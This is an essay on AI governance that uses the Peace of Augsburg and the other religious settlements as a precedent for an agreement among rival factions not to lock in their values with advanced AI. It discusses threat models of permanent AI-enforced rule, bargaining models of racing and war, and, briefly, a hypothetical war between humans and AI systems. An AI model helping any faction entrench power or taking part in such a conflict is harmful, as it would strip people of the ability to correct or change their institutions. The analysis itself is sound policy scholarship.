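# Religious Settlements After the Wars of Religion as a Precedent for Preventing AI Value Lock-In

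## The question and the wars it looks back to

The religious settlements of sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Europe were legal agreements under which Catholics and Protestants, after long wars, stopped trying to impose one faith on everyone. Each side still believed its own church was the true one, but accepted terms short of victory because the other side accepted them too.

These agreements are a possible precedent for handling a problem in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). A faction, meaning any state, movement, company or religious party that wants its own order to prevail, may come to think that advanced AI would let it make that order permanent, and that a rival could do so first. Factions that think this have reason to race each other. The question is whether they could agree, as Catholics and Protestants did, that none of them will win for good.

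### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or institutions controls the future and nobody can realistically change it. Under the more technical definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The paper's definition of global value lock-in comes closest to what rival factions fear. It describes an event after which powerful actors, who might previously have ended up with many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

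The difference between the two definitions matters in borderline cases. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid the phrase "almost impossible to change" because it raises the question of who finds it impossible. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers their definition for a related reason. In the central cases, the people in power could change society but never will, and the word "realistically" has to cover those cases. The uncertainty definition also counts human extinction as lock-in, which is broader than a comparison with religious war needs.

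Rulers have often tried to make their order last, and many have failed. Finnveden and colleagues list the usual causes: foreign invasion, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours other values, and revolt by people the regime depends on. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. In England, the official religion changed three times between 1547 and 1559 as one monarch succeeded another.

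Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove most of these causes. Their argument has three steps:

1. An institution could store its values without loss. AI systems that understand the values in detail could judge new cases, digital error correction would keep the stored copies accurate, and copies in many places would survive local accidents.
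2. The institution could carry those values out faithfully. AI systems would replace human officials and soldiers, and the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system whenever it suspected that newer ones had drifted.
3. If the institution also had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a competitor from forming.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. One value they give as an example is reverence for a particular religion.

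The claim is about what would be feasible, and Finnveden and his co-authors say little about whether anyone would choose it. It assumes that people learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and his co-authors regard the first and third steps as solid and the second as less certain, and they are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth by giving up growth and new technology. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that even a power in command of the whole planet would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule could not be assumed to last forever. Finnveden and his co-authors make the same exception, but a billion years under a rival's rule would still be worrying.

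The second step matters most for the comparison with the past. A regime can never be sure of its human supporters, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect permanent loyalty to be much easier to secure from AI supporters. Sixteenth-century rulers had to rely on people, and their generals changed sides and their heirs converted.

### The factions

The most visible contest is between the United States and China. Some analysts believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that this possibility alone could set off an arms race. It quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also argues that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival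 gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one faction to overpower all others. But it acknowledges that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to picture one nuclear power attacking another over a programme that looks harmless.

Factions exist inside countries too. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to sign a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, then complained of a supplier that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The article, published in a libertarian magazine, favours training AI models to be more libertarian. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*,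 a column in The Indian Express, describes the American reliance on private capital, the European concern with rights and the Chinese emphasis on state capacity as competing philosophies of power.

None of this is evidence of a plan for permanent rule. The libertarian writer wants limits on what governments can do, and the officials and companies want influence over a technology they are using now. The case for worry rests more on factions' fear of their rivals than on their declared aims, because a faction that does not want to rule forever may still race to prevent a rival from doing so.

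A no-lock-in settlement is an agreement among rival factions that none of them will make its own order permanent for everyone. Each faction could hold its values as firmly as before and keep arguing for them. The settlement is narrower than an agreement to halt AI development, since factions could keep building AI systems. It is broader than a ceasefire because it covers what a faction may do after winning as well as how it may fight.

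### The division of Western Christianity

In 1500 nearly all of western and central Europe belonged to one church under the pope. In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, attacked the sale of indulgences, which the church offered as remissions of punishment for sin. The quarrel soon widened to the question of who had authority in religion. The pope excommunicated Luther in 1521, but some German princes and cities took his side and reformed worship in their lands. A second Protestant movement, the Reformed, grew up in the Swiss cities. John Calvin of Geneva became its best-known teacher, and it spread to France, the Netherlands and parts of Germany.

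This split produced confessions, which are churches defined by an official statement of faith. The three that matter here are the Catholic, the Lutheran and the Reformed (or Calvinist). The Lutherans presented their statement, the Augsburg Confession, to the emperor in 1530. Written statements made it possible to tell who belonged to a church, and the later treaties relied on that.

Rulers on both sides thought they had a duty to suppress error. The oldest argument for this duty came from Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* explains, he at first held that nobody can be forced to believe, since only faith from inner conviction pleases God. He changed his mind when a breakaway group, the Donatists, threatened to divide the church. He now argued that love required force if nothing else could save a person's soul, and he cited converts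 who had sincerely accepted the truth after being coerced. Thomas Aquinas, the leading theologian of the medieval church, later allowed limited toleration but was especially strict about heresy.

On this view, a ruler who left heretics alone failed the people in his care and exposed others to the same danger. Most rulers also doubted that a country with two religions could hold together, because subjects who rejected the king's church might go on to reject the king. Protestants had begun by appealing to conscience, but they soon acted on similar beliefs. In 1529 Lutheran and Catholic members of the imperial assembly made the Anabaptist practice of adult rebaptism punishable by death. Geneva burned the theologian Michael Servetus for heresy in 1553. The Protestant scholar Sebastian Castellio condemned both Catholic and Calvinist persecution the following year, but his view was in the minority.

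The fighting went on, with intervals, for about a century.

| Years | Place | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1546–1547 | Holy Roman Empire, a union of largely self-governing territories, most of them German | Emperor Charles V defeats the Schmalkaldic League, an alliance of Protestant princes and cities. In 1548 he imposes a largely Catholic form of worship. |
| 1552–1555 | Holy Roman Empire | Protestant princes under Maurice of Saxony revolt and overturn the emperor's terms. The Peace of Augsburg follows. |
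| 1562–1598 | France | Catholics and Reformed Protestants, known as Huguenots, fight a series of civil wars. In 1572 Catholics kill thousands of Huguenots in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. King Henry IV issues the Edict of Nantes in 1598, with limited rights for the Huguenots. |
| 1568–1648 | Netherlands | Dutch provinces revolt against Philip II of Spain, over taxes and self-government as well as his persecution of Protestants. Spain recognises their independence in 1648. |
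| 1583–1588 | Cologne | The archbishop converts to Protestantism and tries to keep his office and territory. Catholic forces drive him out. |
| 1618–1648 | Holy Roman Empire | A Protestant revolt in Bohemia grows into the Thirty Years' War, in which Denmark, Sweden, Spain and France also fight. The Peace of Westphalia ends it. |

The Catholic side twice came close to imposing its terms in Germany, but its military success did not last long enough to settle the religious question. Charles V won his war in 1547, but Maurice, who had fought on his side, turned against him five years later and undid his gains. In 1629, after a run of victories, Emperor Ferdinand II issued the Edict of Restitution, which ordered Protestants to return church lands. Sweden invaded the next year, and by 1635 the emperor had given up the edict.

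The wars were never only about religion. In the Thirty Years' War, Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic emperor and later joined the war itself, because the French crown feared the emperor's family, the Habsburgs, more than heresy. This weakens the precedent somewhat, since people fighting partly over land and dynastic power may be more willing to compromise than people who believe everything of value is at stake.

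### What toleration meant

Toleration is putting up with beliefs or practices that one judges wrong and could try to suppress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into three parts: an objection to the belief or practice, a reason for accepting it that outweighs the objection without removing it, and a limit beyond which acceptance stops. Someone who is indifferent to his neighbours' beliefs, or who approves of them, is not tolerating them in this sense, because he has no objection to them.

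Toleration also differs from religious liberty, which is a general right to practise any religion or none. A ruler can tolerate one minority and persecute another, and he can withdraw the permission later. The Edict of Nantes was toleration of this kind, granted by the king to a minority that had to accept its inferior position. Augsburg was closer to a bargain between groups of roughly equal strength, and it excluded the Reformed and the Anabaptists. The French jurist Jean Bodin, writing in 1576, defended toleration on purely political grounds, as the better policy for a state already divided by religion, but he did not argue for general religious liberty.

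The phrase "could try to suppress" needs some care because, under the encyclopedia's definition, enduring something one is powerless to stop is not toleration. A weak party can still be tolerant if it would refrain from persecution even when it had the power. It is much less clear whether the signatories of 1555 would have refrained. Many of them may have accepted a modus vivendi, an arrangement that the parties keep because it serves their interests given the present balance of power. If a faction accepted a settlement against AI value lock-in, its rivals would have the same doubt about what it would do if it later gained a decisive advantage.

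### The argument from precedent

The case for treating the religious settlements as a guide has four premises:

1. Rivals who each want to win can each do better by agreeing that nobody wins.
2. Religious rivals made such agreements.
3. The agreements held.
4. What held them would also be present with advanced AI.

If all four are true, there is reason to think that factions divided over the future of AI could make a no-lock-in settlement and keep it. The argument is an analogy, so its strength depends on how closely the two situations match in the relevant respects.

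The next section, "Why rivals who each want to win might agree that nobody wins", discusses the first premise, a claim about bargaining that could be true even if nobody had ever acted on it. The sections on the Peace of Augsburg and the Peace of Westphalia discuss the second premise. The exclusions at Augsburg qualify that premise, because only the parties strong enough to demand legal protection received it.

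"How long religious settlements lasted and what ended them" is about the third premise, and "Whether a truce of convenience can become stable" covers why some agreements might outlast the balance of power that produced them. The word "held" is loose, because the Thirty Years' War began 63 years after Augsburg, which was a long peace by the standards of the time but very short compared with the periods that Finnveden and his co-authors discuss.

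The fourth premise is the riskiest. "What 'nobody locks in' could mean for advanced AI" works out what factions would be promising each other, and "Whether advanced AI removes what held the settlements together" compares the conditions of 1555 and 1648 with those that AI might create. One difference is that after the peace of 1555 broke down, the survivors could negotiate another in 1648. If one faction broke a no-lock-in settlement and locked in its own order, the others would have no second chance to negotiate.

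## Why rivals who each want to win might agree that nobody wins

The first premise is that rivals can each do better by agreeing that nobody wins. Whether this is true depends on how much each side values the compromise, how likely each side is to win, and how much a struggle would use up or destroy.

### A model with two factions

Suppose two factions, A and B, each want to lock in their own order. Each gives its own lock-in a value of 1 and its rival's a value of 0. Each gives a settlement without lock-in a value v between 0 and 1, and v may differ between them. A faction with a v of 0.6 would be equally happy with the settlement and with a gamble that had a 60% chance of its own lock-in, a 40% chance of its rival's, and no other losses.

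If the factions struggle, A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p. The struggle also costs each faction c, whether it wins or loses. On average, then, A can expect p − c from a struggle and B can expect 1 − p − c. Each faction accepts the settlement if it is worth at least as much as the struggle:

- A accepts if v_A ≥ p − c_A
- B accepts if v_B ≥ 1 − p − c_B

Adding the two lines together removes p and leaves a joint condition:

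v_A + v_B + c_A + c_B ≥ 1

If the total is below 1, at least one faction would refuse whatever the balance of power. If it is 1 or more, both accept as long as p is between 1 − v_B − c_B and v_A + c_A. The table gives three cases in which both factions have the same v and each has a c of 0.1. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for princes or AI companies.

| Value of the settlement to each faction (v) | Total of the two v's and two c's | Range of p in which both accept |
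|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | none |

In the middle row, the settlement is worth 0.45 to each faction. Each would prefer a coin toss for total victory, worth 0.5, if the toss involved no losses. They settle only because a struggle would cause losses, and a faction with a 56% chance of winning would still refuse to settle.

The value of v also depends on how much a faction dreads its rival's victory. Suppose a faction rates its own lock-in at 10 points, a settlement at 5 and its rival's lock-in at 0. Its v is 0.5. If it rates the rival's lock-in at −90 instead, v rises to 0.95, because the settlement is now 95 points above the worst outcome on a 100-point scale. Fear of a rival is a reason to race, but also a reason to accept a settlement that would remove the danger. The stronger incentive to settle is partly offset because any given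 losses from the struggle are a smaller share of the longer scale.

### What the quantities meant to a prince

For a Lutheran prince around 1550, the best outcome was Lutheran worship throughout the Holy Roman Empire. The worst was Catholic worship in his own lands, the return of the church property he had taken, and perhaps the loss of his title. After his victory in 1547, Emperor Charles V had taken the title of elector from John Frederick of Saxony and given it to John Frederick's cousin Maurice.

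To the prince, a settlement was worth less than victory but more than defeat. He could keep his own form of worship and his gains at home, but he had to leave other rulers' subjects in what he considered error. His chance of winning a war depended on troops, money and allies, and on whether the emperor was busy fighting France or the Ottoman Empire. War also meant paying soldiers, going into debt, seeing villages burned and risking capture.

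For the emperor, the largest change was in p. If his v was 0.6 and his c was 0.1, then with an 80% chance of winning he would have refused to settle, because a struggle would be worth 0.7 to him. With a 50% chance, a struggle would be worth only 0.4, so he would have preferred to settle. These figures are invented, but they fit the order of events. Charles imposed his own terms when he was strong in 1548, and he had to bargain after Maurice turned on him in 1552.

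The model treats a faction as one person with one set of preferences, which was not quite true even of a prince. The people who decide to fight may also not be the ones who suffer from it. A prince could lose a war and keep his life and comforts while his peasants starved, and the c in his decision reflected only his own losses. The same problem could arise in AI development if executives or officials expected to share in the gains from winning while everyone else bore the danger of a hasty race.

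### Why costly wars still happen

It is puzzling that wars happen if both sides lose something by fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the standard treatment of this puzzle in political science. In his model, two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and war is a costly lottery for the whole of it. A state that wins with probability p and has a cost of fighting c should accept any share larger than p − c, and its rival should concede any share smaller than p plus the rival's own cost. The costs of war therefore create a range of peaceful deals that both prefer to fighting.

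Fearon illustrates this with two people who can either split $100 however they like or each pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

This is a special case of the settlement model. When two sides divide a fixed good, their shares add up to 1. If those shares replace the two v's, the joint condition holds however small the costs are. The sides can also adjust the split to match the balance of power.

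However, Fearon's result guarantees only that some bargain beats fighting, not that a no-lock-in settlement does. When v is 0.2, both factions in the table would reject a no-lock-in settlement, but both would do better to draw lots for lock-in, with A's chance of winning set at p, than to fight for it. A would then expect p instead of p − c, and B would gain in the same way. But the loser of the draw would have to accept permanent defeat without a fight. Premise 1 therefore requires both that factions lose something by fighting and that they place a fairly high value on a world in which nobody has won.

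Fearon gives two main reasons why states sometimes miss an available peaceful bargain. One is that each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. If both people in the $100 example are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give both of them that much.

Overconfidence also makes a no-lock-in settlement harder to reach. The two v's and two c's must add up to at least the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning, which can be more than 1 when they disagree about who would win. In the first row of the table, where the v's and c's total 1.4, a settlement is just possible if each side puts its chances at 70%, but not if each puts them at 80%. In the middle row, estimates of 60% each are enough to prevent a settlement.

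Talking does not easily solve this problem, because a weak state has the same reason as a strong one to claim to be strong. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought an immediate attack would give Japan about a 50 percent chance of winning. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, Japanese leaders would have accepted a compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe what they said about the quality of their forces. States also keep their military plans secret because they would lose an advantage by revealing them.

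Advanced AI could make these disagreements worse. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI systems and argues that the two sides would probably disagree about their chances, because scores on AI tests do not translate into odds of winning a war and there are no earlier wars of this kind to consult. Both reasons also apply to human factions whose power rests on AI. Another of Goldstein's reasons, that humans and AI systems may analyse evidence in very different ways, applies less well, since rival governments would still consist of people and might use similar AI advisers.

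Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides can fail because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it, for example because its power is growing or it could cheat in secret.

### Salvation as an indivisible good

Fearon finds a third explanation less convincing, which is that some goods may be impossible to divide. A quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, and only one could be king. But Fearon points out that states usually dispute many things at once, so one side can give way on one matter in return for money or concessions on another. Princes of earlier centuries often bought, sold and partitioned land. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. When states treat something as indivisible, he thinks the cause is usually domestic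 politics rather than the nature of the thing.

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* takes the same view, using a religious holy site as its example. An article in *Security Studies*, summarised by the Belfer Center at Harvard, gives indivisibility more weight. It argues that indivisible issues and long time horizons may explain a significant part of the violence since the end of the Cold War. It connects both with nationalism and religious belief, and uses Russia's two recent wars in Chechnya as its case.

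The hardest case for the settlement model arises when religious belief extends a person's time horizon beyond death. A ruler who believes that heresy sends people to hell for eternity may think a settlement permitting heresy is hardly better than defeat, which would put his v near 0. His c may also be near 0, because c, as in Fearon's model, is the cost of war relative to the stakes, and he may think that nothing lost in a war matters much beside an eternity in hell. Two such rulers could not settle at any balance of power.

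Belief in damnation is not enough to produce this result, though. A ruler who simply wants to save as many souls as possible also cares how many he would lose in defeat. Suppose a settlement would put 60% of the people in his church and 40% in his rival's, while victory would win him everyone and defeat would leave him nobody. Then his v is 0.6, and a rival who counts the same way has a v of 0.4. These sum to 1, so even a tiny cost of war leaves room for a deal at some balance of power. Such a ruler treats souls much as Fearon's states treat territory.

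To reach a v near 0, he must also believe, for example, that heresy will spread until no true believers remain, or that God will punish a whole country for allowing it. Many people did fear that heresy would spread, but that was a prediction about what would happen under a settlement, and experience could change it.

A ruler may also doubt whether force saves anyone. If Augustine's first view was right, forcing people into church gains them nothing, and a victory is worth little more than a settlement that protects those who already believe. The sincere converts he later cited count against this, as does the possibility that the children of reluctant converts might grow up as believers. Rulers who disagreed about how people come to believe would have valued the same treaty very differently.

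War could endanger souls as well as bodies. Soldiers died without the last rites, and villages lost their priests. A Catholic ruler who took this seriously would have weighed the souls that war put at risk against those it might save.

None of these arguments would persuade a ruler who thought he had a duty to suppress heresy whatever the consequences. The model would not describe him, because he would not be weighing outcomes. He might still accept a truce if he lacked the power to do his duty, but it would probably last only until he had that power.

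People who refuse to sell what they hold sacred may still compromise if the terms are right. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, draws on psychological research by Philip Tetlock and others, and reports that offering people money for a sacred value makes them less willing to give way. They are more willing to concede one sacred value in return for another. On this account, each side would more readily give up some power over worship in exchange for protection of its own worship than sell its claims for land or money.

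### The fundamentalists who imagine an atheist

Factions that hold incompatible beliefs might also agree because each of them could be wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal for the design of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), Yudkowsky (2004) imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build one. They have the technical skill to succeed and al-Qaeda's usual morals, but they are afraid of making mistakes. They want Islam to spread across the stars, and they know that an error of theirs could ruin this future.

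One of them suggests imagining that an atheistic American Jew is building a superintelligence. What advice would they give him to make sure that even he did not ruin the future of Islam? They should follow the same advice themselves, since they are sinners too. A colleague proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it commands, but another objects that he would never take that advice. They have to recommend something he could accept, and the best way to persuade him would be to point out that he would want them to do the same.

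The programmers therefore cannot tell him to install their religion. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to rely on his present opinions, and to have the AI work out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be. Because they could not ask him to include only Muslims, they would ask him to include everyone. Yudkowsky then asks what he would advise the terrorists to do, and adopts that advice as his own policy. He proposes an AI that would act on what humanity as a whole would want under those conditions.

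The argument has an obvious gap, because someone may sincerely want his enemy to follow a rule and still see no reason to follow it himself, especially if he expects to finish first. Yudkowsky's reasoning works best for people who doubt their own judgement, or who expect others to reason as they do. He deliberately leaves out projects run by people who simply want to own the world. He also admits he does not know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over.

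The terrorists accept the plan partly because they expect to benefit from it, since they believe that people who thought for long enough would see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky presumably expects something else. Suppose each side is 70% confident that its own view will prevail among people who are free to reflect, and values a settlement accordingly. Both then have a v of 0.7, and the joint condition holds even if struggle costs nothing. They cannot both be right, but this disagreement makes a settlement easier to reach, whereas a disagreement about military strength makes it harder.

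Catholics and Lutherans could be similarly optimistic, since each side could hope that preaching and argument would eventually bring the other back. But if peace depends on this hope, a side that starts to lose the argument also has less reason to keep the peace.

### Gains from compromise

A settlement can give the parties more of what they want, as well as helping them avoid losses and risks. Tomasik, who prioritizes reducing suffering, imagines a race to build the first AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so racing has an expected value of 50 for each.

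Now suppose the welfarists offer to keep some of every species and remove only 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. The ecologists might consider this about 60% as good as complete victory, and the welfarists would also get 60% of what they want. In the settlement model, v is then 0.6 for both sides, so an agreement is possible even if the cost of struggle is zero. This works because each side gives up what matters least to it.

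The parties do not need equal power to gain from a compromise. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, they will want at least 80 and the welfarists at least 20. Tomasik applies a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Under the trade-off Tomasik assumes between the two sets of values, the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both gain, although the terms favour the stronger side, which Tomasik thinks is unavoidable. Tomasik also thinks a faction can make such a bargain without giving any moral weight to its rival's wishes.

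Compromise offers less to some kinds of faction. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and neither minds risk, each values a guaranteed share of the world's resources exactly as much as an equivalent chance of taking everything. Only the losses from fighting give them a reason to settle. A faction whose satisfaction rises faster than its resources would rather gamble. Tomasik's example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this person, half the available matter is worth a quarter as much as all of it, so v is 0.25, and two such factions could settle only if c were at least 0.25 for each. Tomasik expects such people to be rare.

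Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, discusses trade between moral views. One group might want something close to an ordinary good life for everyone, and another might want as much happiness as possible on a cosmic scale. If the first took the Milky Way and the second took every other reachable galaxy, both could get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share resources. People who care only about pleasure and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society of beings with plenty of both.

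Religious rivals are poorly suited to this kind of trade, as an example in the Forethought essay shows. Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's and Bob's values seem more alike, but each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia. Nobody can worship both gods in the same act, so neither Annie nor Bob can satisfy the other without a large sacrifice.

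On this reasoning, Catholics and Protestants could trade more easily over other things they cared about, such as land, titles and peace, because they valued these in different proportions. AI factions may be in a similar position. Two governments that both want to be the world's leading power would have little to trade on that point, even if their other aims were compatible. They might do better to exchange concessions on trade, security or control of their own regions. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect trade to work badly between people who always want more resources, and think great wealth and AI-assisted reflection might make such people more common.

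The terms of a settlement also affect v. For example, if a settlement left later decisions to a majority vote, the majority could ban things it cared little about but a minority valued highly. A small faction would then have good reason to put a low value on the agreement, even if everyone kept it.

### Threats and extortion

Where factions can trade, they can also threaten each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about cruelty to animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If Bob gives in, he loses resources to purposes he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably think the world would be better if Alice had never existed.

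Unlike a trade, extortion does not have to leave both parties better off by their own standards. It exploits what someone cares about most, so a faction with strong moral concerns is an attractive target. For example, a Catholic bishop with Lutheran subjects could have threatened to expel them unless a Lutheran neighbour gave back a monastery.

The danger is greatest if people carry out some of their threats. On many moral views, terrible things are worse than good things are good, and they may also take fewer resources to produce. On such views, a future society that spent even a small part of its resources on carrying out threats could lose most of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose much of what they own to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

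Threats can also prevent a settlement. Suppose both factions would value a peaceful settlement at 0.6, but each sees a 10% chance that its rival will later carry out a threat with a result worth −2, far worse than the rival's lock-in. The settlement's expected value then falls to 0.34 for each faction (0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 2). If each also avoids a loss of 0.1 by not fighting, their combined total drops from 1.4 to 0.88, which is too low for both to accept at any balance of power. Outright victory would not carry this risk, because a faction that had locked in its own order would have no rival left to threaten it.

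Factions negotiating a no-lock-in settlement would therefore need protection against extortion as well as conquest, and it is not clear that they could get it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that rival groups would necessarily agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable if they did. They admit that they have not studied the problem closely. There is little public research on it, partly because writing about threats may encourage people to make them.

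## Division by territory in the Peace of Augsburg

The Peace of Augsburg (1555) was a law of the Diet, the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire. It let each secular prince choose between the Catholic and Lutheran confessions and make his subjects follow his choice, as long as he stopped trying to impose it on other territories. In the settlement model, this raised the value of compromise (v) for the princes, whose consent mattered, while the peasants who had to conform had no vote.

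### Why Charles V could not impose a solution

Charles V first hoped to reunite the church by discussion. At Regensburg in 1541, Catholic and Protestant representatives agreed on justification, the doctrine of how God accepts sinners as righteous, but not on the number of sacraments or on what the church was. Charles still issued provisional terms, which barred Protestants from winning new followers. When they objected, he gave them a secret declaration whose concessions practically cancelled those terms. His brother Ferdinand did something similar in 1555.

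After his victory in 1547, Charles tried force. In 1548 he imposed the Augsburg Interim, a form of worship that kept most Catholic practice but let priests marry and lay people receive wine as well as bread at communion. He meant it to last until a general council of the church could end the division. Lutheran territories resisted it, and Catholic princes and the papal court disliked it. Meanwhile the Council of Trent restated Catholic doctrine in 1551 and 1552 and condemned the Protestants again.

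After Maurice of Saxony revolted, Ferdinand negotiated with the rebels at Passau in the summer of 1552. By then even Catholic princes wanted a lasting peace, because they feared that the religious quarrel would never be settled. Under the Treaty of Passau, Charles dropped the Interim, freed the Protestant princes he had captured, and promised to leave the Lutherans alone until the next Diet. He would not promise more, because he did not accept that the division was permanent.

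According to the Bavarian history and culture portal bavarikon, Emperor Charles V and his councillors had come to believe that they could no longer defeat Protestantism. Charles still refused to take responsibility for a peace with it, so he stayed away from the Diet and gave his brother Ferdinand full authority to act. Armin Kohnle's *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555* contrasts him with Ferdinand, who embraced the peace to avoid further conflict. By the time of the Diet, each side had beaten the other once, in 1547 and 1552, which probably made both less prone to the overconfidence that Fearon counts among the causes of war.

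The Diet that met at Augsburg in 1555 took up religion first, as the most pressing matter, but soon found that it could not settle questions of doctrine in the time it had. The delegates explained their reasoning in the opening sections of the *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555* (translated by David Luebke, University of Oregon). They recalled that Diets had been trying to make a religious peace for thirty years or more, and that several agreements had failed because the parties still distrusted each other and nobody felt secure. They therefore postponed the question of which religion was true and negotiated a peace that did not depend on the answer.

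### What the estates agreed

The peace was between the emperor and the imperial estates, meaning the princes, bishops and cities with a seat in the Diet. Ferdinand issued the text on 25 September 1555 in his own name. German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)* gives the main clauses in English.

The first of these (§14) generally banned private war. No one was to attack, rob or besiege anyone else for any reason, or shelter people who did. Estates could also not cut off each other's food supplies or interfere with each other's trade.

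In the Peace of Augsburg, the emperor and the Catholic estates promised not to make war on any estate because of the Augsburg Confession, or to force it to give up Lutheran worship (§15). The Lutheran estates likewise promised to leave Catholic estates in possession of their religion, lands, rents and tithes (§16). The peace protected Lutheran worship where rulers had already established it "or may hereafter" establish it, so a prince who was Catholic in 1555 could turn Lutheran years later and still be protected. Both sides could go on seeking reunion, but only by peaceful means.

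Historians call the ruler's legal power to decide the public religion of his territory the right of reformation. The term does not appear in these clauses. The right follows from the promise not to interfere with an estate's religion, together with §23, which barred estates from drawing another's subjects to their own religion or protecting them against their lord. Thomas Brady's *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)* traces the idea to the Diet of Speyer in 1526, which told each ruler to act in a way he could answer for to God and the emperor.

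People often sum up the settlement with the Latin phrase *cuius regio, eius religio* ("whose the regime, his the religion"), which Joachim Stephan, a law professor at Greifswald, coined about thirty years after the treaty. Brady gives the date as 1586. The phrase is a fair summary of the general rule, but it leaves out the exceptions and suggests that rulers always used their power to decide their subjects' religion. When the elector of Brandenburg became a Calvinist in 1613, most of his subjects remained Lutheran.

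Subjects who could not accept their ruler's religion had the right to sell their property and leave with their families, after paying any taxes they owed and a reasonable fee for release from servile obligations (§24). Lords kept their customary rights over serfs, so the right to leave may have been worth little to many peasants. It did not protect subjects who wanted to stay and worship differently. But dissenters who could afford to move now had a lawful alternative to conforming, and in an Empire of several hundred territories, the nearest one that shared their religion might not be far away.

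The peace also suspended Catholic bishops' religious jurisdiction over Lutherans until the two sides reunited (§20). Lutheran rulers could keep the monasteries and other church property they had already taken and turned into churches, schools or charities, unless it belonged to institutions directly under the emperor or the clergy had still held it at the time of the Treaty of Passau in 1552 or later. Ferdinand ordered the Imperial Chamber Court, the Empire's supreme court, to reject lawsuits over the property they could keep (§19).

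Some free cities, which answered only to the emperor, already had both Catholic and Lutheran worship. The treaty barred each side in these cities from abolishing the other's services or taking its property (§27). The two confessions therefore had to live side by side, which the rest of the treaty was designed to avoid. Luebke notes that many such cities came to give the two religions official equality, known as parity.

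The peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans, and everyone else was "altogether excluded" (§17). The exclusion applied to the Anabaptists, who had no princes to speak for them, and the Reformed, who had few followers in Germany in 1555 but soon gained more.

The estates disagreed about what should happen if a bishop or abbot became a Lutheran. Many bishops and abbots ruled territories and might have expected the same choice of religion as other princes. Under the ecclesiastical reservation (§18), a prelate who left the Catholic Church had to give up his office, lands and income at once, and the clergy entitled to elect his successor would choose a Catholic. The clause states that the two sides could not agree and that Ferdinand was imposing the rule on the emperor's authority.

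On the day before the peace, Ferdinand signed a separate document in favour of Protestants who lived under Catholic bishops and abbots. Europäische Religionsfrieden Digital's *Declaratio Ferdinandea* (2013) is an edition of the original German. The Lutheran estates had told Ferdinand that many knights, towns and communities in church territories had followed the Augsburg Confession for years, and that war between rulers and subjects would surely follow if their lords tried to force them out of it. The Catholic estates objected, and again the two sides could not agree, so Ferdinand decided that nobody was to force these subjects to give up their religion before a final reunion.

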